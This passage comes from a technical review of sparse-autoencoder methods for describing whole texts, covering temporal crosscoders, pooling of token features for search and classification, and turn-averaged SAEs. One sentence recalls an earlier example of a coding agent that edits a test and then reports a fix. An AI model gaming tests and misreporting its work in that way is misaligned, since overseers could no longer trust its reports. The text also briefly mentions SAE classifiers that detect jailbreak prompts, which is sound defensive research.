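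Because each position in the window has its own matrix, the dictionary may also need several copies of the same feature, one for each place a phrase can appear. As the window moves along the text one token at a time, "the process by which" appears first at the end of the window, then in the middle, then at the start. Nothing learned about the phrase in one place automatically applies in another. If the windows don't overlap, there are fewer codes to read, but some phrases will fall across a boundary.

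It is also uncertain how often a feature would use its whole window. *fmxcoders* (2026) examined standard crosscoders that join activations from several layers. On average, only one or two layers effectively determined whether a feature was active, even though the sizes of its decoder directions were spread evenly across the layers, which would suggest that it belongs to all of them. Similarly, a feature with a window of positions might reconstruct five tokens while responding to just one of them, and its decoder would not show this. Researchers could check by removing one position at a time from the encoder's input and recording how the feature's strength changes.

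### TempBench

TempBench is a set of tests that compares temporal crosscoders with other designs in two synthetic settings and four that use real data. The same team developed the crosscoders and the tests. Temporal crosscoders outperformed both conventional designs and other temporal ones in both synthetic settings and in two of the four with real data.

This is a good result for a simple method, but in half of the real settings some other design did at least as well. Synthetic data is helpful because the experimenter knows the correct features, but the experimenter also chooses its structure. If that structure consists of short patterns in a fixed order, a window has an obvious advantage. The team also designed the tests to evaluate its own method, so results from tests that other groups designed would be stronger evidence.

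Temporal crosscoders detected backtracking at a 40% higher rate than conventional SAEs and were 15% more effective at inducing it. These gains are relative, so the detection rate could have risen from 10% to 14% or from 60% to 84%, and only the second would make a dependable detector.

Backtracking is a sensible place to look for an advantage because it is a sequence in which the model abandons a plan and then turns to something else. A single activation may hold a trace of both steps, but a window contains them separately. However, a window is also more likely to include a word such as "wait". The rewritten passages of Wang and colleagues lack such cues, so they would help to show whether the crosscoder detects the change itself or just picks up more of the wording around it.

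A window feature has an advantage for inducing a behaviour because it has several directions. Steering with an ordinary feature adds the same vector at every chosen token. With a window feature, one could add the first direction at one token, the second at the next, and so on, which might suit a behaviour that unfolds over several words. The gain of 15% is smaller than the gain in detection, so recognizing a pattern may be easier than producing it.

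### Duration and order

The two designs can represent different things. Suppose one feature marks the rejection of an idea and another marks a new proposal. "That fails, so try induction" is backtracking because the proposal follows the rejection, while "Try induction, but that fails" has the same two features in the opposite order and is not backtracking.

A Persistent SAE has a state for each feature, and each state depends only on that feature's own entries. Suppose the features for "rejection" and "proposal" both have a coefficient of 0.9, and each receives an entry of 10, five tokens apart. By the second entry, the earlier feature's state has fallen from 1 to 0.59, while the later one's is 1. A reader can compare the states to work out which entry came last, but the comparison can give the wrong order if the coefficients or entry strengths differ. The memory also doesn't create a feature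 for "rejection, then proposal".

A window feature can represent the order of a rejection followed by a proposal. For example, the encoder for a two-position window could add the strength of rejection at the first position to the strength of proposal at the second, then subtract 1.5. If each has a strength of 1, the right order gives 0.5 and the feature is active. The reverse order gives −1.5, and either one alone in its expected position gives −0.5. The activation rule sets both negative values to zero. However, the feature can also be active without a proposal, since a rejection with a strength of 2 gives 0.5 by itself. It also can't detect a proposal three tokens after the rejection, because the window covers only two positions.

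A window can also include text that comes after the token of interest. In the garden-path sentence "The old man the boat", a code for the whole sentence can reflect that "man" is a verb. A persistent state at "man" cannot, because it depends only on the text up to that word. Including later text helps describe the sentence, but it is a drawback for explaining what the language model computed at "man", because the code would contain information the model did not have at that point.

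Neither mechanism can connect distant events by itself. The coding agent in the earlier example edits a test and reports a fix thousands of tokens later. A window of 20 positions would contain at most one of these events, and a state with a half-life of eight tokens would decay to almost zero between them. Either design could still detect the connection if the language model's activations at the report contained some trace of the edit, but a per-token SAE could find that trace too.

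## Pooling token features after encoding

The easiest way to describe a whole text with sparse features is to run an ordinary per-token SAE and then pool its codes, which means combining them into one code with a single value per feature. A 1,000-token reply, for example, gets one code instead of 1,000. Pooling works with published SAEs, so it needs no new training.

### Sum, mean and maximum

If feature $j$ has strength $f_{j,t}$ at token $t$ of a text with $n$ tokens, the three usual ways to pool are

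$$\text{sum}_j = \sum_{t=1}^{n} f_{j,t}, \qquad \text{mean}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} f_{j,t}, \qquad \text{max}_j = \max_{t} f_{j,t}.$$

Suppose that in a 200-token text, feature A is active on one token with a strength of 10, and feature B is active on 100 tokens with a strength of 0.5.

| Feature | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one token at 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 10 |
| B: 100 tokens at 0.5 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

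Feature B is five times as high as feature A by sum or mean, but A is twenty times as high as B by maximum. Within one text, the sum and the mean always rank features the same way, because they differ only by a factor of $n$, the number of tokens.

Sums, means and maxima respond differently to text length. If a 200-token text continues in the same way for another 200 tokens, the sums double while the means and maxima stay the same. If the extra 200 tokens don't activate a feature, its sum and maximum stay the same and its mean halves. Sums therefore tend to be higher for long texts, and a mean can make a single important remark in a long text almost impossible to detect.

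Max pooling is sensitive to text length because each feature has more chances to activate in a longer text. A feature that activates by mistake on one token in 1,000 will appear in about 10% of texts with 100 tokens and 63% of texts with 1,000 tokens.

These effects can be large for long documents. *SAE-FiRE* (2025), a method for predicting earnings surprises from company conference call transcripts, sums codes over up to 20,000 tokens. If a feature has the same average strength in two calls, its sum is four times as large in a 20,000-token call as in a 5,000-token call, so a classifier could be relying partly on call length.

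### Searching with pooled features

Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, used sums to search collections of documents. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the token activations of three retrievers, which are models that turn texts into vectors so that a program can match queries to documents. They summed the codes over each text and took the square root of every sum, then treated the results as word counts in BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. Feature $j$ adds the following to the score of document $d$ for query $q$:

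$$w_j(q)\,\mathrm{IDF}(j)\,\frac{w_j(d)\,(k_1+1)}{w_j(d)+k_1 K_d}, \qquad K_d = 1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{average length}}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the square root of the sum, $|d|$ is the document's length, and $\mathrm{IDF}(j)$ is larger for features that occur in few documents. The fraction levels off as $w_j(d)$ grows, and $K_d$ lowers the score of long documents, which counters the length bias of the sum. In the example above, the square root shrinks B's lead over A from a factor of 5 to 2.2. With the team's default of $k_1 = 8$ and a document of average length, BM25 reduces it to 1.7.

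The table gives average nDCG@10 scores on BEIR, a collection of 15 search tasks. nDCG@10 rates the order of the first ten results, and a perfect score is 1. Ordinary BM25 on words scored 0.419.

| Retriever | Its own scoring | Pooled features with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

The gain for Contriever is substantial, but the gain for Nomic depends on tuning the BM25 settings for each task, as Clavié and colleagues did. On the 14 tasks for which they report both tuned and default results, the pooled features average 0.527 with default settings, compared with 0.530 for Nomic's own scoring. GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for every token and compares them individually, does better without the SAE.

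Max-pooling consistently did slightly worse than summing. Clavié and colleagues suggest that this is because the maximum discards repeated weak activations, which are also evidence of what a document is about. The scoring formula mattered much more than the pooling method. Replacing BM25 with a plain dot product on five of the tasks lowered Nomic's average from 0.582 to 0.381, probably because features that occur in almost every document then count as much as rare ones.

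Pooled features can also help find texts by a property they have but don't mention. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and took the maximum activation of each of an SAE's 65,536 features across each text's tokens. For a query, their program finds features with matching descriptions, has a language model pick the relevant ones, and ranks texts by a weighted sum of those features. When the query described a model stuck in a repetitive loop, the SAE features returned texts that repeated themselves, while a dense embedding (a single vector for the whole text, without readable entries) returned texts about loops.

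They tested 30 to 50 such queries on each of six collections of 10,000 texts. The scores below are mean average precision, which is 1 if every relevant text ranks above every irrelevant one. The dense method uses an OpenAI embedding model and example phrases that a language model writes for each query.

| Texts | Dense embedding | Pooled SAE features | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
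| Chat replies | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

Neither method is clearly better overall, but they find different texts, so combining them helps on every collection except the reasoning traces. The two methods' scores differ far more on individual queries. The SAE features scored 0.480 and the dense method 0.066 for chat prompts that contain emojis, but for prompts that ask for a story, the scores were 0.110 and 0.719.

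### Classifying texts

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, summed the codes and replaced each sum with 1 if it was above 1 and with 0 otherwise. Both A and B in the example would become 1. Length still matters, because a feature with a strength of 0.5 per token passes the threshold when it is active on three tokens but not when it is active on only two.

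They used the results to detect toxic text, harmful prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The SAE classifiers reached F1 scores above 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and often did better than classifiers based on word counts or on the model's activation at the last token. However, the SAE classifiers used information from every token, while the activation classifiers used only the last one, so the advantage could come from pooling rather than the SAE.

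Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested that possibility. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes beat plain ones on 2.2% of datasets. With max-pooled codes, on 60 datasets, they won 19.6% of the time against plain last-token probes. The team then gave the plain probes a way to pool as well:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t} a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{s} e^{x_s \cdot q}}.$$

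The probe learns a vector $v$ for what to detect and a vector $q$ for how much to weight each token. When this probe was added to the baselines, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, which means that more than half of their apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

An earlier comparison by other researchers used a baseline that took the maximum of each number in the plain activations across tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method works poorly. It puts the baseline at a disadvantage because the individual numbers in an activation usually have no meaning of their own, while each entry of an SAE code is at least supposed to have one.

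The choice between mean and maximum seems to matter less. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a new kind of SAE, found mean pooling slightly better in 35 classification tasks with texts of up to 128 tokens. For probes without an SAE, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that taking the highest score over all tokens was worse than using the last token's score in all six cases, by up to 0.10 in AUC. But the probes had learned their directions from last tokens only, so this mainly shows that such directions don't transfer well to other positions.

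For accuracy alone, there is little reason to prefer pooled SAE features to a good plain probe. Their advantage is that researchers can see which features a classifier relies on, and can look for differences between texts without first deciding what to classify.

### Comparing collections of text

Jiang and colleagues compared datasets by calculating the share of texts in each dataset where each feature is active at all, then subtracting the shares. A language model turned the largest differences into hypotheses, and another checked them against the texts. In a test with known differences, such as film genres or tones of voice, the top five features scored 0.75 to 0.8 on average, where 1 means that a feature matched the true difference and 0.5 means that it was related to it.

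They then compared Grok-4's replies to 1,000 prompts with nine other models' replies to the same prompts. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. Across their comparisons, the SAE method found larger differences than asking a language model to compare the replies directly, which cost two to eight times as much.

The counts depend on length because a feature needs only one active token to count as present. If one model writes longer replies, many features will be more common in its replies for that reason alone. The language-model check confirms that a property is present, but it doesn't rule out length as the reason for a difference between models. Comparing replies of similar length would help control for this.

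The same counts can reveal features that tend to occur together. If $p(i)$ is the share of texts with feature $i$ and $p(i,j)$ the share with both, Jiang and colleagues use normalised pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)},$$

which is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that only ever occur together, even if they are rare. They looked for pairs with a high value but dissimilar descriptions. When they hid 10 texts with an artificial link among 990 others, such as Croatian text full of emojis, this method found the link. A language model that read the same texts found it only sometimes, depending on their order.

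Text length can make unrelated features seem linked here too, since long texts are more likely to contain any two features. Suppose two unrelated features each occur in 10% of short texts and 60% of long ones, and half of the texts are long. Their NPMI is then about 0.24, well below the cut-off of 0.6 that the team used in one of its tests, so a strict cut-off would remove such pairs.

In 10,000 examples used to train the model Tulu-3, the method linked features for mathematics and lists in the prompt to a feature for hope in the reply, because many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The team then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase, especially for maths problems with several parts and a named character, but also for some coding problems. This is probably the best argument for using pooled features for exploration,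 because nobody had to suspect the link beforehand and the team could confirm it by testing the model.

### Preference data and the length of replies

Bhalla and colleagues applied mean pooling to an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two replies from an AI assistant. For 1,000 pairs from the dataset's harmlessness portion, they averaged each feature of their Temporal SAE over each reply, then subtracted the chosen reply's average from the rejected reply's.

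Some of the features that were stronger in rejected replies concerned crime, violence and social etiquette, as expected. Others seemed irrelevant, including "transition words and phrases", "legal and formal language" and "quotes and speech". The team suspected that these features reflected reply length, and found that rejected replies averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8. The seemingly irrelevant features also correlated much more strongly with the difference in length than the safety-related ones did.

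Mean pooling divides by length, so longer replies don't automatically get higher values. The features differed because longer replies have different content, such as transition words, which one-sentence replies rarely need. With sum pooling, a feature with the same average strength in both groups would have been about 30% higher in the rejected replies, making the differences harder to interpret.

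Bhalla and colleagues explain that raters often had to choose between a detailed harmful reply and a short, irrelevant one, and preferred the short one, so the finding doesn't mean that people disliked long replies. A model trained on these choices could still learn to favor short or unhelpful replies. Counting tokens would have shown the difference in length without an SAE, but the features gave the team a reason to count.

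The features are ranked by raw differences in strength. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, point out that this can favour a strong feature that separates two groups poorly over a weak one that separates them well. The top feature in the ranking was "varied text concepts", and "the word the" and "phone numbers" were also among the top 15. Dividing each difference by the feature's average strength would make the ranking more reliable.

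### Signals that pooling cannot recover

Pooling after encoding can only combine features the SAE has kept. As in the photosynthesis example, stronger features of individual words can crowd out a shared topic. If a topic with a strength of 0.9 is dropped at all 100 tokens of a text, its sum, mean and maximum are all zero. Averaging the 100 activations before encoding would keep the topic at 0.9, but would shrink a feature that occurs once with a strength of 6 to 0.06. Wang and colleagues argue for averaging first because each token has a separate budget, and Der and colleagues have compared the two approaches directly.

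Pooling also discards order. If "That fails, so try induction" and "Try induction, but that fails" activate the same features in their matching parts, their pooled codes are identical. In practice the codes would differ somewhat, because the model's activations at each token depend on the text before it.

The descriptions of pooled features still come from short examples of where each feature is active, and they can be wrong or too narrow for a whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". When Jiang and colleagues tested different tones of voice, one of the top features for an "organized" tone was described as being about transitions between questions and answers in educational material. They therefore wrote new descriptions for the top 200 features before comparing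 models. New descriptions based on similar texts also improved their search results.

Counts also depend on how the SAE divides a concept. Suppose 40% of the texts in one dataset and 20% in another express sadness. A single feature for sadness would show a difference of 20 percentage points. If the SAE instead has eight features for different kinds of sadness, each covering an eighth of these texts, each would show a difference of only 2.5 points. Jiang and colleagues ignore differences below 3 points, so their method would miss this one.

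Splitting also affects similarity. Jiang and colleagues failed to recover the emotion labels of a dataset of tweets. They suggest that an SAE with many more features for sadness than for surprise may separate kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise. Combining related features can help, and their search worked poorly when it relied almost entirely on the best-matching feature. But someone has to decide which features belong together, using only the features' descriptions.

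## Averaging activations over a turn before encoding

A turn-averaged SAE averages the language model's activations over all the tokens in a turn, then encodes the average with an ordinary SAE. Pooling instead encodes each token first and then averages the codes. Averaging first gives each turn one code with about the same number of active features, whether the turn has 20 tokens or 2,000. A weak signal that runs through the whole turn also no longer has to be strong enough to be among the few features encoded at each token.

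Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged activations over a turn before encoding them, in a preliminary report for *Circuits Updates* from Anthropic's interpretability team. They wanted fewer feature strengths to read per transcript, and fewer features for syntax or for the particular tokens that express a decision. The idea came from research on persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as flattery. Researchers find a persona vector by averaging a model's activations over replies that show the trait and subtracting the average over replies that don't. If averages contain traits clearly enough for this to work, training a dictionary on averages might reveal many traits without anyone having to name them first.

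### Why the order matters

For a turn with $n$ tokens, a turn-averaged SAE computes

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t, \qquad f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,\bar{x} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}),$$

whereas mean pooling computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x_t + b_{\mathrm{enc}}).$$

With the same weights, the two results would be identical without the sparsity rule $\sigma$, so they differ only because of which values $\sigma$ sets to zero and when it does so.

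Suppose a reply has 100 tokens and the dictionary has three perpendicular features. An apologetic tone has a strength of 0.6 at every token. A grammatical component alternates between 2 and −2. A person's name has a strength of 20 at one token and 0 elsewhere. The sparsity rule sets any strength below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

| Feature | Encode with threshold 1, then average | Average, then encode with threshold 1 | Average, then encode with threshold 0.3 |
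|---|---|---|---|
| Apologetic tone | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Grammatical component | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person's name | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Encoding before averaging loses the tone and gives the grammatical component the highest mean, because the rule discards the negative values that would have cancelled the positive ones. Averaging before encoding lets these values cancel and preserves the tone, but it reduces the name's value from 20 to 0.2.

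The middle column shows why the SAE has to be trained on averages. Most components are weaker in an average than in a single token, so a threshold that suits single tokens is too high, and here it leaves the code empty. With the lower threshold, the code misses only the name, and the relative squared error is 0.04/0.40, or 10%.

### Averaging as a low-pass filter

Averaging is the simplest example of a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and removes fast ones. If a component fluctuates randomly from token to token with a typical size of 1, its average over $n$ tokens has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A steady signal keeps its full strength, while a signal that occurs at only one token shrinks to $1/n$ of its strength.

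Averaging over 100 tokens therefore shrinks the fluctuations from 1 to 0.1. A steady signal of 0.5 is unchanged by averaging, so it goes from half the size of the fluctuations to five times their size. A signal of 10 on a single token averages to 0.1, so it falls from ten times the size of the fluctuations to the same size. In general, averaging over $n$ tokens multiplies the first ratio by $\sqrt{n}$ and divides the second by $\sqrt{n}$, so a longer turn makes a steady property easier to detect and an isolated remark harder. Real fluctuations often last for several tokens, so they cancel more slowly than this calculation implies.

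Older evidence suggests that fast and slow changes in activations carry different information. *Language Through a Prism* (2020) applied such filters to the individual neurons of BERT, an earlier language model. After low-pass filtering, which keeps only slow changes, the activations worked well only for classifying topics. Filters that kept faster changes were better suited to identifying parts of speech, and mid-range filters to identifying dialogue acts, meaning what an utterance does in a conversation.

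Turn averages should keep some of that middle range, because each turn has its own average. If one reply refuses a request and the next complies, their averages can differ, even though averaging removes changes within each reply. A refusal in one sentence of a long, otherwise helpful reply is harder to detect, since most of the average comes from the other sentences.

### Keeping the detail of individual tokens

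A decoupled design keeps token detail by dividing each activation into the turn's average and the token's departure from it:

$$x_t = \bar{x} + (x_t - \bar{x}).$$

One SAE encodes the average activation over the turn, and another encodes how each token's activation differs from that average. This works as a description because a reader can find the tone of the turn in the first code and a specific name in the second.

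Splitting each activation into the turn's average and a remainder doesn't work for attribution, which traces how features at one position influence features at later ones. The average includes the whole turn, so both parts of an early activation depend on later tokens. Suppose three activations are the numbers 1, 1 and 4. Their average is 2, so the first activation becomes 2 + (−1). If the last activation were 7, the average would be 3 and the first would become 3 + (−2), even though the language model's activation at the first token is still 1. The changes cancel when the parts are added, but a diagram that treats the parts as separate features would show a later token influencing an earlier one, which is impossible in a model that processes text from left to right.

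The nested SAE of Der and colleagues avoids this subtraction. It has one dictionary of 32,768 features, and the first half, the inner features, must also reconstruct the turn's average. Apart from details of training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \bar{x} - \hat{x}_{\mathrm{inner}} \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ can use every feature, $\hat{x}_{\mathrm{inner}}$ uses only the inner ones, and $\alpha$ is 1. The structure resembles a Matryoshka SAE, except that the smaller dictionary has a different target. It also resembles the high-level group of a Temporal SAE, but the inner features have to account for a whole turn rather than agree with the previous token.

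The nested SAE produces a code for every token, so describing a turn still requires pooling those codes. When the team did this and took the 128 strongest features, about 99% were inner features. The list was therefore close to what a turn-averaged SAE with half as many features would give, with little token-level detail. That detail is more useful for attribution, where the nested SAE accounted for more of the model's computation than the other designs did.

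### Training and reconstruction

The main experiments used 3,584-dimensional activations from layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, about 70% of the way through the model. Every SAE had 32,768 features and used BatchTopK with an average of 128 active features per input. For the turn-averaged SAE, each input is the average activation over a whole turn.

The training data were assistant turns from *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a collection of a million conversations between the public and 25 language models. The turn-averaged SAE trained on roughly 1.6 million different turns, with three passes over them, for about 4.7 million averages in total. The per-token SAE trained on about 266 million tokens in a single pass. Training on turn averages therefore takes little compute, but a rare kind of turn may appear too few times to get its own feature.

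The conversations are older than Qwen-2.5, and Vicuna, another open model, wrote more of the replies than any other model. Qwen therefore processed the replies as input and didn't generate them. A feature that detects flattery in this material shows that Qwen represents flattery in text it is given, but not that the same feature is active when Qwen generates flattery. The features involved in the two cases may well overlap.

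The nested SAE had a normalised error of 0.167 on single tokens, compared with 0.162 for the per-token SAE, so adding the second target increased the error only slightly. At layers 16 and 21, on either side of the one used here, turn-averaged SAEs had errors of 0.123 and 0.088 on assistant turns. A per-token SAE would probably reconstruct averages less well, because its training data contain none.

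An SAE can misread vectors that differ from its training data, such as steering vectors, which are added to activations to change a model's behaviour. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, gave an SAE a steering vector for accepting correction and a vector of zeros. The same feature was strongest for both, at 95 and 89. The steering vector was so short compared with ordinary activations that the encoder's bias almost entirely determined the result. Making it longer did not solve the problem, because a steering vector is a difference between activations and lacks the component that all activations share.

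A turn average keeps that shared component, so the problem should be milder. But the average still differs from the single-token activations on which a per-token SAE learned its weights and threshold. Averaging shrinks many token-specific components and leaves weak components from across the turn. A feature can then fall below a threshold that was set for single tokens, as in the apologetic tone example.

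The low errors of turn-averaged SAEs also aren't directly comparable to errors on tokens, because the two tasks aren't equally difficult. Averaging reduces the differences between turns much more than what all turns share, and a large shared part lowers the normalised error. If the shared part made up 80% of the squared length of the averages, an error of 0.088 would be 44% of the variance between turns, though the real share may be quite different.

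SAEs trained only on assistant turns had reconstruction errors 1.5 to 3 times as high on user turns as on assistant turns. At layer 21, the error was 0.088 on assistant turns and 0.272 on user turns. Training on both reduced the error on user turns to 0.101 and left the error on assistant turns unchanged. Agent trajectories also contain tool outputs, such as error logs and web pages, so an SAE trained on chat would probably need examples of those too.

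### A wrong answer to a number puzzle

Der and colleagues illustrate the method with an exchange in which a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant answers 95 instead of the correct 88. The strongest features of the per-token SAE concern digits, arithmetic and number systems. The strongest feature of the turn-averaged SAE is described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles".

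One would hope to find this sort of property at the level of a turn, because the error lies in the relation between "does not contain the digit 9" and "95" rather than in any single word. Another active feature, for confidently stating incorrect answers, also responded to the claim that 119 is the largest prime number below 100. The nested SAE also had a feature for wrong answers to puzzles, and one of its strongest examples gives "transit" as an eight-letter word ending in R.

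It is less certain that the first feature detects the error. Both published examples of it are wrong answers to puzzles about leaving out a digit, and the chatbots in the training data often failed at such puzzles. If nearly all of these puzzles in the data had wrong answers, a feature that only recognised the type of puzzle would get the same description. Changing 95 to 88 and measuring the feature again would settle this. The evidence for the second feature is stronger because its examples include a different kind of question, but it would be useful to test both features on matched right and wrong answers.

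The team found these cases by inspection and chose them because the contrast was clear. The cases show that a turn-averaged SAE can surface a feature about errors where a per-token SAE surfaces features about numbers. The larger evaluation gives only indirect evidence of how often this happens.

### Documents of 30,000 tokens

An average has the same number of dimensions however long the text is, so a turn-averaged SAE can encode a whole document. Der and colleagues tried this on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens from LongBench v2, a benchmark for long texts. These documents are not chat messages and are about 150 times as long as the average training turn. For comparison, the team summed the per-token and nested codes over each document.

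The first published example is a financial document of 26,920 tokens about investing in technology companies. All three SAEs had features for stocks and company finances, but only the turn-averaged one had a feature for macroeconomics. The second is a research paper of 30,023 tokens on drawing grass in computer graphics. The turn-averaged SAE had features for computer graphics, video games and academic writing. The per-token SAE's list included programming and academic writing, but not computer graphics.

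That omission fits the idea that features of individual words can crowd out a topic. But the second example also contains apparent false positives. Der and colleagues count deep learning and AI research among the aspects that the turn-averaged SAE identified, yet the paper in that example describes a way of drawing each blade of grass as a geometrical object in real time. The per-token and nested SAEs had features for deep learning too. This is probably because the research papers people discussed with chatbots were often about machine learning, so the dictionaries have no separate feature for technical papers on other subjects.

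If wrong features count as additional coverage, a longer and less accurate list will look better. The team selected these two documents from about 50, so they show that the method can work at this length but not how reliable it is. Averaging also dilutes short passages. A 270-token passage contributes only 1% of the average over a 27,000-token document, so the method would almost certainly miss a single admission of fraud in an annual report.

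### Identifying a turn and describing it

For a larger comparison, Der and colleagues took 2,000 turns that the SAEs had not seen in training and made five lists of features for each turn. One list came from the turn-averaged SAE, and the other four came from the per-token and nested SAEs, each with sum and max pooling. In each of four tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, either judged the feature descriptions or wrote the reference text.

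The discrimination test measures whether a list of descriptions identifies its turn. The judge sees one list and ten texts, nine of them random, and has to choose the text the list describes. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

The coverage tests measure how completely a list describes the turn. Claude first fills in a summary with 24 fields, such as topic, tone, structure, certainty and intent. In the pairwise test, the judge compares two lists of equal length with the summary and picks the more complete one. Testing all ten possible pairs of lists took 20,000 comparisons. In another test, the judge ranks all five lists at once.

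The last test of coverage replaces the judge with an embedding model, which turns the summary fields and the feature descriptions into vectors. For each field, the program finds the three most similar descriptions and averages their cosine similarities.

| Feature list | Right turn among ten | Pairwise comparisons won | Average rank of five | Similarity to summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
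| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

Max-pooled token features are best for identifying a turn, and turn-averaged features are best for describing it. A reply with a recipe for cardamom buns suggests why the two rankings are opposite. A feature for spices that activates strongly on one word would be enough to pick the reply out from nine random texts, and max pooling puts such features at the top. But that feature would add little to a summary that covers the reply's structure, tone and intended reader. Features for step-by-step instructions and a friendly tone would cover more of these, but they would also fit many other replies.

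The turn-averaged SAE's 73.9% is still a little low, because random chat messages usually differ in subject and a good general description should often be enough to tell them apart. Some failures may come from very short or generic replies, and others from vague features, such as the one in the dictionary described as "Generic essay-style responses on broad topics".

The 87.9% win rate is an average over four opponents, one of which, the max-pooled nested list, lost nearly all its comparisons. The turn-averaged list won 79.7% of the time against max-pooled token features. The published averages imply that it won at least 72% against sum-pooled ones, and the short account by Der and colleagues gives 77% against per-token features. These margins are still large, and they are a better guide than the average to what someone would gain by replacing a pooled per-token SAE.

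The lead shrinks further when the judge sees all five lists together. The turn-averaged list has an average rank of 2.03, which puts it ahead of 74% of its opponents, compared with 88% in the pairwise test. The judge ranked it first 44% of the time, where chance would be 20%. In the embedding test, its lead over the sum-pooled nested list is only 0.005, though the order of the five lists stayed the same whether the program used the one, two or five most similar descriptions. The turn-averaged list comes first in both the embedding test and the judge's ranking, but the sum-pooled nested list comes second in the former and fourth in the latter.

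### What the coverage tests reward

The summaries favour general features by design. Only two of the 24 fields, domain and topic, directly concern what the text is about, and Claude was instructed not to quote or paraphrase the text. For a reply that compares apples with oranges, the topic field contains "two common fruits" but not the name of either fruit. A per-token feature for apples would describe the reply correctly but match this summary less well than a feature for comparisons.

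This is reasonable if the goal is to find features for the general character of a turn. But the result then shows only that turn-averaged features better describe the listed properties, not that they contain more information about the turn. Someone looking for a leaked password or the name of a chemical would care about the details that the summary leaves out.

The wording of the descriptions is a more serious problem. A language model described the features of both kinds of SAE, but from different prompts, because a turn-averaged feature has one strength for a whole turn and a per-token feature has a strength at each token. It described one per-token feature for poetry as "Tokens within rhyming poetry lines across diverse topics" and a turn-averaged one as "Assistant generating creative poems, verses, and rhyming content". These two features might be active on much the same replies, but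 the judge is given only the descriptions, and the second sounds more like a description of a reply.

The embedding test has the same weakness, since it compares the wording of descriptions with that of summaries. A fairer comparison would write new descriptions of the per-token features from whole turns, using the features' pooled strengths. Doing so could plausibly close part of the gap, since Jiang and colleagues found that new descriptions from similar texts improved their searches.

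### A judge that fell to chance

The judge's answers also depended on how the team asked for them. A common way to get an answer in a fixed format is prefilling, which means writing the first few words of the model's response and letting the model continue. Der and colleagues ran the pairwise test with and without prefilling, using Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model.

| Judge | Turn-averaged wins, all opponents | Turn-averaged wins against per-token maximum |
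|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, prefilled | 49.1% | 50.6% |
| Sonnet, not prefilled | 83.1% | 74.8% |
| Haiku, prefilled | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Haiku, not prefilled | 62.7% | 67.8% |

With prefilling, Sonnet's choices were no better than chance. The lists are unlikely to be equally good, because the opponents include the max-pooled nested list, which is so poor that a working judge should reject it nearly every time. That alone would lift the average well above 50%. Prefilling may force the judge to choose before it has compared the lists, but this doesn't explain why Haiku favoured turn-averaged features more strongly with prefilling than without.

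Der and colleagues reasonably discard the prefilled Sonnet results. The other three setups show an advantage in the same direction, but the results range from 63% to 83%, so its size is uncertain. Even Sonnet without prefilling has two published averages, 83.1% here and 87.9% in the main results. These differences matter more than sampling error, which is below one percentage point for 8,000 comparisons if treated as independent.

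Language models wrote the descriptions, designed and filled in the summary fields, and did most of the judging. Der and colleagues name this dependence as a limitation. It makes agreement between the tests weaker evidence than it would be if people had described some of the turns.

The best outside support comes from Wang and colleagues, whose Mean-Chunk SAE applies the same averaging to passages of ordinary text. A judge found a general concept in 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK. For each feature, the judge saw ten texts on which it was strongly active, but no description of the feature or indication of which SAE it came from. The wording of descriptions therefore could not have produced the difference, although the judge was again a language model.

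## Encoding a passage to predict the one beside it

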